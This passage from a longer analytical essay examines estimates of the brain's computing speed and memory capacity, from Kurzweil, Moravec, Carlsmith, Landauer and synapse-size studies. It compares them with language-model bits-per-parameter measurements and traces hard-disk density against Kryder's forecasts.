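The figure of 10^16 is also older than this justification. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he began his structural estimate with nearly the same multiplication. A connection that takes five milliseconds to reset can act 200 times a second, so 10^14 connections perform roughly 10^16 "synaptic transactions" per second. But this time he allowed about 1,000 calculations for each transaction and arrived at 10^19.

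The extra factor of a thousand allows for nonlinearities, where signals that arrive together have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Kurzweil treated 10^19 as an upper bound. He thought copying a particular person's knowledge and personality might require that much, but that 10^14 to 10^16 would probably be enough to match human abilities.

### One multiplication with different inputs

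Most estimates that start from the brain's parts use some version of the same formula:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

None of the three inputs has an agreed value. The table uses figures from Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom, including earlier estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
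| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Operations per second for the brain | 10^14 | 10^17 | 10^19 |

The low and middle answers differ by a factor of a thousand, though no single input differs by more than a factor of ten. Kurzweil's allowance for nonlinearities widens the gap to a factor of 100,000. Researchers could settle the number of synapses with better anatomy and the average rate of signals with better recordings. The last input is harder to determine because it depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters to what the brain achieves.

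The way a program handles time can raise the total further. An event-driven simulation calculates only when a signal arrives, while a time-driven simulation advances in small fixed steps and may update every synapse at every step. With 10^15 synapses, 1,000 steps per second and 10 operations per update, the total is 10^19 operations per second, even if most of the synapses are silent. Event-driven programs do not always need fewer operations, because in a densely connected network some signal is nearly always arriving, and the program also has to keep the queue of coming events in order.

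### Demand at different levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for brain emulation, which means running a model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They made a separate estimate for each level of biological detail, multiplying the number of things the model must track by the operations per update and the updates per second. They also worked out the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing. In the table, the first year is based on the price trend for supercomputers, which is faster, and the second on the trend for ordinary computers.

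| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each section | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 |
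| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 or 2119 |
| Every molecule separately | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom called their estimates "quite debatable", and at least one entry contains an error. For individual neurons, they list 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 given in the table. The table covers 28 powers of ten, so a tenfold error hardly matters.

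Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought three of the levels were the most plausible for emulation. According to AI Impacts (2015), these were the ones that require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. The highest figure is ten million times the lowest, a difference that moves the date by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. Kurzweil could fairly say that an error of a factor of a hundred or a thousand in his own estimate would move it by only a few years.

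None of this refutes 10^16 as an estimate of the operations per second needed to match what people do. A machine can do that without tracking proteins, just as an aeroplane flies without feathers. The higher figures matter if engineers can reproduce human abilities only by copying the brain closely, so whether Kurzweil's figure is enough depends on how much of the brain's detail they can leave out.

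### How complicated a single neuron is

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to model the neuron itself. The simplest standard model, integrate-and-fire, adds up incoming signals and produces a pulse when the sum crosses a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the flow of charged particles through channels in the cell's membrane. Sandberg and Bostrom included estimates of how much computation each model needs, made by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who also devised his own model. He counted how many of a list of biological features, mostly firing patterns, each model could reproduce.

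| Model | Features reproduced | Operations per millisecond | Operations per second for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 21 | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

Izhikevich's model reproduces slightly more features than Hodgkin–Huxley with about one hundredth of the computation, which suggests that some of the physics is unnecessary. It does this by imitating the pattern of pulses without representing the processes that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts a coarse version at 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, but at hundreds or thousands with higher accuracy or smaller time steps, by which point the model has lost most of its computational advantage.

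These figures also leave out the synapses and the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Modellers once commonly treated dendrites as passive cables that carry signals to the cell body. Researchers have since found that a branch can produce its own electrical spikes and respond specifically to signals that arrive close together. A single branch can therefore perform some of the computation that a whole neuron performs in simpler models.

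To represent this, modellers divide a neuron into compartments and calculate the voltage in each. Detailed models may use thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Carlsmith, note that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations. Simulating a whole brain takes about 6 × 10^17 operations per second with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron, and 1.2 × 10^21 with 10,000. Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.2 × 10^18 for 10,000 compartments, apparently because they treated the number of operations per millisecond as the number per second.

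In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one large neuron from its input. The modeled neuron came from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A network needed five to eight layers to match the model at a resolution of one millisecond. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from how these receptors interact with the dendrites.

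The result counts against treating a neuron as one simple unit of an artificial network, but it is less useful for estimating how much computing a brain requires. The networks imitated a simulated neuron, so they could only be as realistic as the simulation. A successful network also shows only that a certain amount of computing is enough, since another method might need less. And a brain may not need each of its neurons to be accurate to the millisecond. If its abilities depend on the combined activity of large groups of neurons, as Moravec assumed, much of what one neuron does could be irrelevant to those abilities.

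### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing would be enough.

His mechanistic method models the brain's working parts in just enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. It gave a range he found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second. He saw reasons for both higher and lower figures, and thought the reasons for lower ones were stronger. Several experts were sympathetic to the range, while others were more sceptical.

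The functional method applies Moravec's approach to the visual cortex as well as the retina. Carlsmith trusted it less because it is unclear what all the functions of the visual cortex are and how much computing it would take to replicate them. Still, he took the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second is not much too low.

Carlsmith's limit method derives an upper bound from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than about 10^22 operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed this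 limit. The chemical levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's table start at 10^25, well above the limit. A simulation at those levels would probably use most of its operations to model chemistry that contributes nothing to the brain's computing.

Merkle had also based his estimate on energy, but he used the amount that nerve pulses actually consume. He arrived at 2 × 10^15 operations per second, with a range of 10^13 to 10^16. His estimate is far below the physical ceiling because a nerve pulse uses vastly more energy than the minimum for erasing a bit.

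The communication method starts from the brain's bandwidth, the amount of information its parts can exchange each second. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly. AI Impacts had tried a version based on traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network that a computer can follow in a second, and estimated the brain's figure at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14. If brains had the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as computers, this would correspond to between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 floating-point operations per second. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratios are similar, and there is reason to doubt it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses the brain as a unit for a civilisation's total computing, cites research that attributes about 95 per cent of neural energy to communication. The brain may therefore do less arithmetic per signal than a computer,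 in which case the method overstates the total.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are required at under 10 per cent. These are his own judgements, and he stressed that neuroscience has no consensus. He also warned that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower figures. It is also easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary, which may make low estimates easier to defend.

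Carlsmith's median of 10^15 operations per second supports Kurzweil's functional figure of 10^16 only in the sense that if the lower figure is enough, so is the higher one. Carlsmith's estimate covers only running suitable software. Producing that software by training takes far more computing, and Moravec and Kurzweil had no comparable estimate for training.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates have not converged. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) applies two formulas to the human brain. The first gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second. That range corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, with 1,000 to 10,000 operations per pulse. Those are the highest firing rates that the pause after each pulse allows, so the result is better read as a peak than as what a working brain needs. The second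 formula starts from an estimate of the brain's storage and gives 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 operations per second. It says that the question has "no canonical answer" and that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17. It treats 10^16 as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. It also notes that including dendrites, and then the slower chemical signals that adjust whole groups of neurons, would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 without making a new calculation.

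Figures between 10^15 and 10^17 have become common mostly because later writers borrow earlier estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. The most important input to these estimates is how much of the brain's biological detail affects its performance, and nobody has yet measured that. Which details a faithful emulation needs is a central and unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Their candidates include the glial cells that surround neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and individual proteins.

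They are more confident about the finest level of detail. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and even powerful computers extend them only to a few millionths, whereas many important processes in a neuron take milliseconds or longer. They therefore expect atomic simulations to supply data for simpler models, not to simulate a whole brain. That makes the 10^43 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table irrelevant in practice, but it doesn't help to choose between 10^15 and 10^22.

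An experiment could help with that choice. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting complete structural, molecular and activity data from the same individual animals, beginning with roundworms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers could then remove one kind of detail at a time from a working model and see when it stops behaving like the animal. Zanichelli's team also expects raw speed to matter less than it did in Kurzweil's argument, because the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the rate at which processors exchange data.

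## How much information a brain stores

The argument's second premise also puts the brain's memory at 10^13 bits. Published estimates range from 10^9 to 10^20 bits. The lowest is based on what people can show they have learned, while most of the higher ones are based on how much the brain's parts could hold.

### Kurzweil's 10^13 and 10^18 bits

Kurzweil based his functional estimate on "chunks", each a single pattern or item of knowledge, such as a face or one meaning of a word.

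1. An expert knows about 10^5 chunks in one field. By Kurzweil's figures, a world-class chess master knows about 100,000 board positions, and Shakespeare used 29,000 words with close to 100,000 meanings. Work on medical expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, suggested that a person can master about 100,000 concepts.
2. Professional knowledge may be as little as 1 per cent of what a person knows, which makes 10^7 chunks in all.
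3. Each chunk takes about 10^6 bits, which makes 10^13 bits.

Outside evidence supports only the first step. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and for the number of bits per chunk Kurzweil cited "my own experience" of designing systems that store similar items. He had built such systems for decades, but his experience shows only how much storage his own programs used. Another programmer might have used far more or far less. A million bits is 125,000 bytes, enough for about 20,000 words of English text. That seems generous for one meaning of one word, though reasonable for a small photograph of a face.

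The total also implies a high rate of learning. To know 10^7 chunks by age thirty, a person would have to learn about one every waking minute from birth.

For his structural estimate, Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 10^4 bits each and got 10^18 bits. The 10^4 bits cover the pattern of connections, the shapes of the synapses and dendrites, and the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. He did not say how much each contributes, but identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes only 37 bits, so nearly all of the 10^4 bits must be for chemistry and shape.

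Kurzweil's date of about 2018 for affordable memory is based on the smaller, functional figure. The structural figure is 100,000 times larger, a gap of nearly 17 doublings. Using it would have moved the date to about 2035 if memory per dollar doubled every year, or to about 2051 if it doubled every two years. His two figures for operations per second differ by a factor of only a thousand, so the choice between functional and structural estimates matters more for memory than for speed.

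Kurzweil defended the smaller figure with what he called the equivalence principle. If two methods achieve the same result, the less efficient one gets credit only for the resources that the more efficient one needs. He considered the brain's way of coding information inefficient, so he rated its memory at 10^13 bits. The principle is reasonable, but it applies only when a more efficient method exists. In 2005 nobody had written a program that held a person's knowledge in 10^13 bits, so Kurzweil was assuming that this much memory would be enough.

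### Measuring what people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much information a normal adult retains from experience. He used measured rates of learning and forgetting instead of guesses about chunks and synapses, and his estimates came to around 10^9 bits.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes Landauer's method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and asked how much information gets through. He analysed his own and other people's experiments, in which subjects read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. After a delay of minutes to days, they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory could help them.

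A correct choice between two equally likely answers is worth one bit, and a correct choice among four is worth two. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so Landauer often compared the subjects with a group that had never seen the material and counted only the difference. He then divided the bits remembered by the time spent memorising and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person learns somewhat more than 10^9 bits in a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes.

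Landauer's estimate is the only one of the older estimates based on measurements of human memory. Merkle found it better supported than those based on counting synapses, but thought it accurate only to within a factor of ten. It leaves out skills, such as riding a bicycle, and working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Because it relies on comparing groups, it also leaves out any knowledge and abilities that both groups already had, including the ability to read and recognise objects, which a machine would also need. Landauer made this limitation clear in the title of a 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

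Kurzweil's functional figure of 10^13 bits is 10,000 times Landauer's, although both are meant to cover what a person knows. To reach Kurzweil's figure in thirty years, a person would have to store about 16,000 bits every waking second. Part of the gap may be justified, because a program may need far more than the minimum number of bits to make an item of knowledge usable. But if Landauer's figure were the right one for the argument, personal computers would have had enough memory well before 2005, and memory would not have affected the forecast.

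### Estimates from impulses and synapses

The highest estimate, 10^20 bits, came from the mathematician John von Neumann in *The Computer and the Brain*. According to Merkle, this figure represents all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime. Merkle thought it almost certainly too high. A brain need not store every signal that passes through it.

Other authors assumed that each synapse stores a few bits and multiplied by the number of synapses. Moravec reasoned that molecular adjustments can put a synapse into a number of distinguishable states, and allowed one byte per synapse. With 10^14 synapses, this comes to 100 million megabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits.

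Moravec saw support for this in the history of computing. From the earliest electronic computers to the supercomputers of the 1990s, machines had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a computer could run through its whole memory in about a second. His estimates for the brain, 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS, have the same ratio. The match is weak evidence, because he had chosen one byte as a round figure. He also attributed the ratio in computers to the preferences of buyers, who found that machines with too little memory were limited and machines with too much were slow. Kurzweil's functional figures do not fit the ratio. A machine performing 10^16 operations per second would need 8 × 10^16 bits by Moravec's rule, 8,000 times what Kurzweil allowed.

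The psychologist Paul Reber gave a much better-known figure in *Scientific American* in 2010, putting the brain's capacity at about 2.5 petabytes, or 2.5 million gigabytes. Many websites have repeated the number, but Reber said little about how he derived it. It equals 2 × 10^16 bits, or 200 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, far more than Moravec's eight.

| Estimate | Year | Method | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
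| Von Neumann | 1958 | All nerve impulses in a lifetime | 10^20 |
| Landauer | 1986 | Measured rates of learning and forgetting | About 10^9 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 synapses at one byte each | 8 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, functional | 2005 | 10^7 chunks at 10^6 bits each | 10^13 |
| Kurzweil, structural | 2005 | 10^14 connections at 10^4 bits each | 10^18 |
| Reber | 2010 | Little derivation given | 2 × 10^16 |

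### How many sizes a synapse can have

When Moravec and Kurzweil wrote, the number of bits per synapse was a guess. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, inferred a value from anatomy. They studied the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories of facts and events. Many of its synapses sit on spines, tiny outgrowths of a dendrite, each with a narrow neck and a rounded head. A larger head generally means a stronger synapse, so the researchers used head volume as a measure of strength.

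The brain can store information in the size of a synapse only if it sets that size precisely. A dial marked from 0 to 100 is of little use for recording a number if it slips by 30 either way. To measure this precision, Bartol's team compared synapses that ought to be the same size. They used pairs in which one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, contacts the same dendrite twice. Both synapses in a pair have received the same incoming pulses and belong to the same receiving cell. If experience determines size, they should match, and any mismatch shows how imprecise the process is.

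The team used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct every synapse in a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. The block contained 287 complete spines and ten suitable pairs, and two other rats supplied seven more pairs. The heads in each pair were nearly identical, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. The figure was 0.39 for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, which were no more alike than spines paired at random. This comparison strongly supports the idea that a shared history makes the synapses match.

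The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The remaining question was how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range. Bartol and colleagues counted two neighbouring sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could assign a spine to the right one 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. Each size then has to be about 17 per cent larger than the one before:

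number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Choosing one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26. The threshold makes little difference. A threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, and even halving the number of sizes would reduce the capacity by only one bit.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the data from that block by another method. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume into non-overlapping bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair. The heads occupied 24 bins. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse could store 4.59 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which makes each synapse's size more predictable and lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

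The new method needs no assumption about an observer's threshold, but the analysis uses the same tissue as the first study, so it is not an independent replication. The estimate of 24 sizes also has considerable uncertainty, with a standard error of 5.4, because it depends on the variation within ten pairs. Samavat and colleagues concluded with more confidence that synapses are not simple on/off switches, which would store only one bit each.

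The storage capacity of synapses may also vary with their location and recent activity. Intense stimulation can cause long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, Samavat and colleagues (2022) examined its effect on the middle molecular layer, another part of the hippocampus. Within 30 minutes, the number of distinct synapse sizes there had risen to ten, equivalent to about 3 bits, and it stayed higher for at least two hours.

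### From one synapse to a whole brain

At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses store about 59 terabytes (4.7 × 10^14 bits). With 10^15 synapses, the count Sandberg and Bostrom used for their emulation estimates, the total is 590 terabytes. The lower total is a little over half of Moravec's estimate, so his guess of one byte per synapse was good. Kurzweil allowed 10^4 bits per connection, about 2,000 times the measured value, but his figure covers much more than synaptic strength.

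News coverage gave a larger number. The Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016) announced the result, and IBTimes UK quoted Terrence Sejnowski, one of the researchers, as saying that it raised conservative estimates tenfold to "at least a petabyte". A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, so at 4.7 bits per synapse a brain would need 1.7 × 10^15 synapses to store that much. If the tenfold increase came from the new measurement alone, the earlier estimates allowed only about half a bit per synapse. Moravec's estimate of one byte (8 bits) per synapse was already higher than 4.7 bits.

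Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses also assumes that the brain can set each synapse independently. The pairs in the study are an exception, because two synapses that always match can store only 4.7 bits together, not 9.4. Merkle raised the general problem in 1988, noting that the brain is highly redundant and that its many synapses may not all add to its memory.

There is no settled way to correct for this. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* notes that theorists have a well-established way to measure the information in neurons' activity but had none for the information in their connections. The paper develops one for Hopfield networks, mathematical models that store each memory across many connections and can recover a whole pattern from part of it. Together, the connections in such a network can hold more information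 about the stored data than the sum of what each holds alone, so examining them one at a time does not reveal how much the network has learned.

The 4.7 bits are also what an anatomist can read with a microscope. A neuron has more difficulty reading a synapse's strength, because the synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a pulse arrives, so one response is a poor measure. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses it would take to average out this noise and achieve the precision they had measured. A synapse that responds half the time would need 145 pulses, and one that responds a tenth of the time would need 1,306. At one pulse per second, that takes between two and 22 minutes. Although the brain can keep the information for a long time, it cannot read it to full precision in the fraction of a second it takes to recognise a face.

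Theorists of memory therefore distinguish the number of states from the amount a network can recall. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) treats the number of states as an upper limit that only an observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. A realistic measure is how much stored information the neurons can reliably retrieve in their output. According to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, published in July 2026, settings that maximise the number of patterns a network can retrieve may leave part of its synapses' capacity unused.

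New memories can also overwrite old ones when each synapse has only a few possible strengths. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that a network of such synapses still stores about as much as one whose synapses can take any value, as long as each neuron has fewer than a critical number of synapses. That critical number is comparable to the numbers in real brains.

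Other omissions make the total too low. The brain can store information by growing a synapse in one place and not another. If a new synapse could reach any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron would store about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength does. The spine's neck may store something as well. Bartol's team found that neck diameters matched closely within pairs but were only weakly related to head size across all the spines. Because some errors make the total too high and others make it too low, and nobody knows how large they are, 4.7 × 10^14 bits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the brain's memory.

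### Retrieval by address and by cue

A computer stores each item at a numbered address and returns exactly the bits that were put there, and reading does not change them. Alcorn and Thompson (2010), in *Inf1-CG Memory 3*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, warned that remembering is not like opening a file on a hard disk, because people reach a memory through its content, recalling a memory changes it, and memories tend to decay.

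A few notes of a song may remind someone of an evening years ago. They recall some details and fill in the rest from general knowledge of how such evenings go, so it is unclear how many bits the memory occupies. A video of the evening would take billions of bits, but someone who can rebuild most of it this way needs to store only what was unusual. This makes Landauer's estimate of two bits per second seem less surprising, because his method counted only what people could not have guessed.

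Brains also use the same parts for storage and processing, unlike most computers, where a disk can be added without changing the processor. The synapses that store what a person has learned also pass on the signals used in thinking. Synapses that help someone keep their balance or see the edge of a table hold information too, but nobody would list it among the things that person remembers. An estimate based on synapses includes this information, while Landauer's does not.

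The two kinds of estimate can therefore both be right, even though 4.7 × 10^14 bits is nearly half a million times 10^9. Landauer expected a large gap. He speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's "hardware" capacity greatly exceeds what it needs for storage. If so, a machine with room for only 10^9 bits could hold the facts but not use them as a person does. Programmers can imitate retrieval by cue with indexes and similar structures, which take extra space. The amount depends on the software, so no one can use the hardware argument to estimate how much memory a machine needs without knowing something about its programs.

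### Bits per parameter in language models

Researchers have recently measured how much information large language models can hold. These models learn to predict text by adjusting their parameters, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, much as the strength of a synapse does. Storage and processing are mixed here too, since the parameters that hold a fact also help compute the answer.

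Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts so they could calculate exactly how many bits of knowledge the training data contained. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a range of designs. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

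Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using random data, which a model can reproduce only by memorising because they contain no patterns to learn. They trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on increasingly large datasets. The amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, models that had reached this limit began to rely more on general patterns and memorised less of the individual examples.

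*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the figure depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter when models memorised random labels. Capacity also depends on how often each fact appears in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through the data.

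These results can be roughly compared with Landauer's figure, because both concern learned information that tests can recover. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 500 million parameters could hold 10^9 bits, and one with 7 billion could hold fourteen times as much. Kurzweil's 10^13 bits would take 5 trillion parameters at 2 bits each, or nearly 3 trillion at 3.6. However, the models were trained on each invented fact 1,000 times, while Landauer's rate came from people who studied the material briefly. A model can therefore hold more facts than a person but learn each one far less efficiently.

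The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse is based on the number of states a synapse can be in, so its counterpart in a computer is the number of bits used to store each parameter. That number is usually larger than the 3.6 bits per parameter, which is the amount of information a whole model can reproduce divided by its number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models kept their full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each parameter was stored in 8 bits, but only 0.7 bits when it was stored in 4. In these models, between a sixth and a quarter of the stored bits held retrievable knowledge.

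No one knows the corresponding fraction for a brain, because the experiment that Morris and colleagues used to find it for a model can't be done on a person. They fed random data to an untrained network until it could hold no more, and then checked every item.

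## Whether storage density kept growing as forecast

The argument's third premise depends on a price trend as well as an estimate of the brain's capacity. Kurzweil estimated the brain's functional memory at 10^13 bits and expected $1,000 to buy that much storage by about 2018. In 2005 this looked like one of the safer parts of his forecast, because hard disks had been improving for half a century and had recently improved faster than ever. Their improvement slowed a few years later.

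### How a disk stores bits

A hard disk is a stack of spinning platters coated with a thin magnetic film. A head on a moving arm flies just above the surface and magnetises tiny regions of the film in one of two directions, which stand for zero and one. A sensor in the head reads the directions back. Areal density, the number of bits per square inch of surface, is the bits per inch along a track multiplied by the tracks per inch across the platter. IBM's first disk drive, from 1956, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch.

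Storage density grew at an uneven rate. According to *2014*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of storage, density rose by about 50 per cent a year until 1971 and then by about 25 per cent a year for two decades. Growth increased to 60 per cent a year with the arrival of magnetoresistive heads, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. Denser disks need more sensitive heads because their smaller magnetic regions produce weaker fields. In 1988 Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg independently discovered a much stronger form of the effect, giant magnetoresistance, in stacks of magnetic and non-magnetic layers a few atoms thick. Disk makers adopted it in the late 1990s, and the two physicists shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics.

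Better sensors do not help if the regions lose their magnetisation. Each region consists of many small magnetic grains, and heat constantly jostles them. The average time before a grain flips by itself is roughly

time = 1 nanosecond × e^(KV/kT)

where V is the grain's volume, K measures how strongly the material holds its direction, and kT is the typical energy of heat at temperature T. If KV/kT is 40, a grain lasts about seven years. Halving its volume reduces the ratio to 20 and the time to half a second.

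If a region has fewer grains of the same size, its edges become ragged and its signal noisy. In a presentation from the disk maker Seagate, Trantham (2026) gives the size of a region as 227 by 28 nanometres at 100 billion bits per square inch and 51 by 13 nanometres at a trillion. The smaller region has room for fewer than ten grains that are ten nanometres across. A material with a higher K would keep smaller grains stable, but the head would need a stronger field to write on it.

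Perpendicular recording, which Toshiba brought to market in 2005, eased this conflict. The regions point up or down through the film instead of lying flat along it, which lets the head apply a stronger field. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) goes further by using a material that the head cannot write on at room temperature. As Maruccia explains in *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB*, a laser in the head heats a small spot for less than a nanosecond. The head sets the spot's magnetic direction while it is hot, and the direction holds once the spot cools.

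### The forecasts of 2005 and 2009

Kryder's law takes its name from *Kryder's Law*, an August 2005 Scientific American profile of Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. Disk density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion, with the last 1,000-fold increase taking less than fifteen years. The magazine called the doubling of processor speed every 18 months "a snail's pace" by comparison. However, a 1,000-fold rise in fifteen years is also a doubling every 18 months, so disks were ahead of Moore's law only if it is stated as a doubling every two years.

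Kurzweil gave a still higher figure in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, saying that magnetic storage "has very regularly doubled every year". Fifteen annual doublings would multiply density by nearly 33,000. The claim is wrong as a description of density over that period, though he may have been thinking of bits per dollar or of a few exceptional years.

Kryder himself expected density to less than double each year. He thought perpendicular recording would reach 400 or 500 billion bits per square inch within four years, and that disks would pass a trillion (one terabit) in about six. That is a tenfold rise in six years, or 47 per cent a year. The profile also described the problem of unstable regions, which gave readers reason not to take the trend for granted.

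In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim, a doctoral student, examined whether any other technology could displace the hard disk by 2020. In *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed that disk density would keep growing at about 40 per cent a year. A small drive with two platters would then hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. A news report on the paper, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the capacity as just over 14 terabytes for the same price. Both capacities are consistent with 40 per cent annual growth, which turns 500 gigabytes into 14 terabytes in ten years and one terabyte into 40 in eleven. The forecast price was therefore between $1 and $3 per terabyte, depending on the capacity used.

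### Forecasts and outcomes

The table's second column shows what density would have been if it had grown by 40 per cent a year from Seagate's 110 billion bits per square inch in 2005.

| Year | Density at 40% growth (billion bits per sq in) | Actual density (billion bits per sq in) | Disk price per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 110 | 110 | $400 (2007) |
| 2010 | 590 | About 400 | $200 (2009) |
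| 2015 | 3,200 | 1,000 | $43 (2013) |
| 2020 | 17,000 | About 1,300 | About $29 |
| 2024 | 66,000 | 1,800 | $16 |
| 2026 | 129,000 | About 2,500 | $20 (2025) |

Several entries are estimates. Lauhoff (2025), an IBM storage researcher, put disk density in 2024 at about 1,800 billion bits per square inch and the price at $16 per terabyte, and reported that density had grown by 8 per cent a year since 2012 and that the price had fallen by 14 per cent a year. The 2020 entries are calculated backwards from the 2024 figures at those rates. The 2010 density assumes steady growth between 2005 and 2012. The 2026 density scales up the 2024 value in proportion to the capacity of the largest drives, which rose from 32 to 44 terabytes on ten platters. The prices mix shop prices with industry averages, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

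Kryder's forecast of a terabit per square inch was about three years late. Seagate reached it in April 2014 with shingled recording, in which tracks overlap like roof tiles, and Toshiba matched it in 2015 without overlapping tracks. This is a respectable result, since he was forecasting six years ahead and faced a known physical obstacle.

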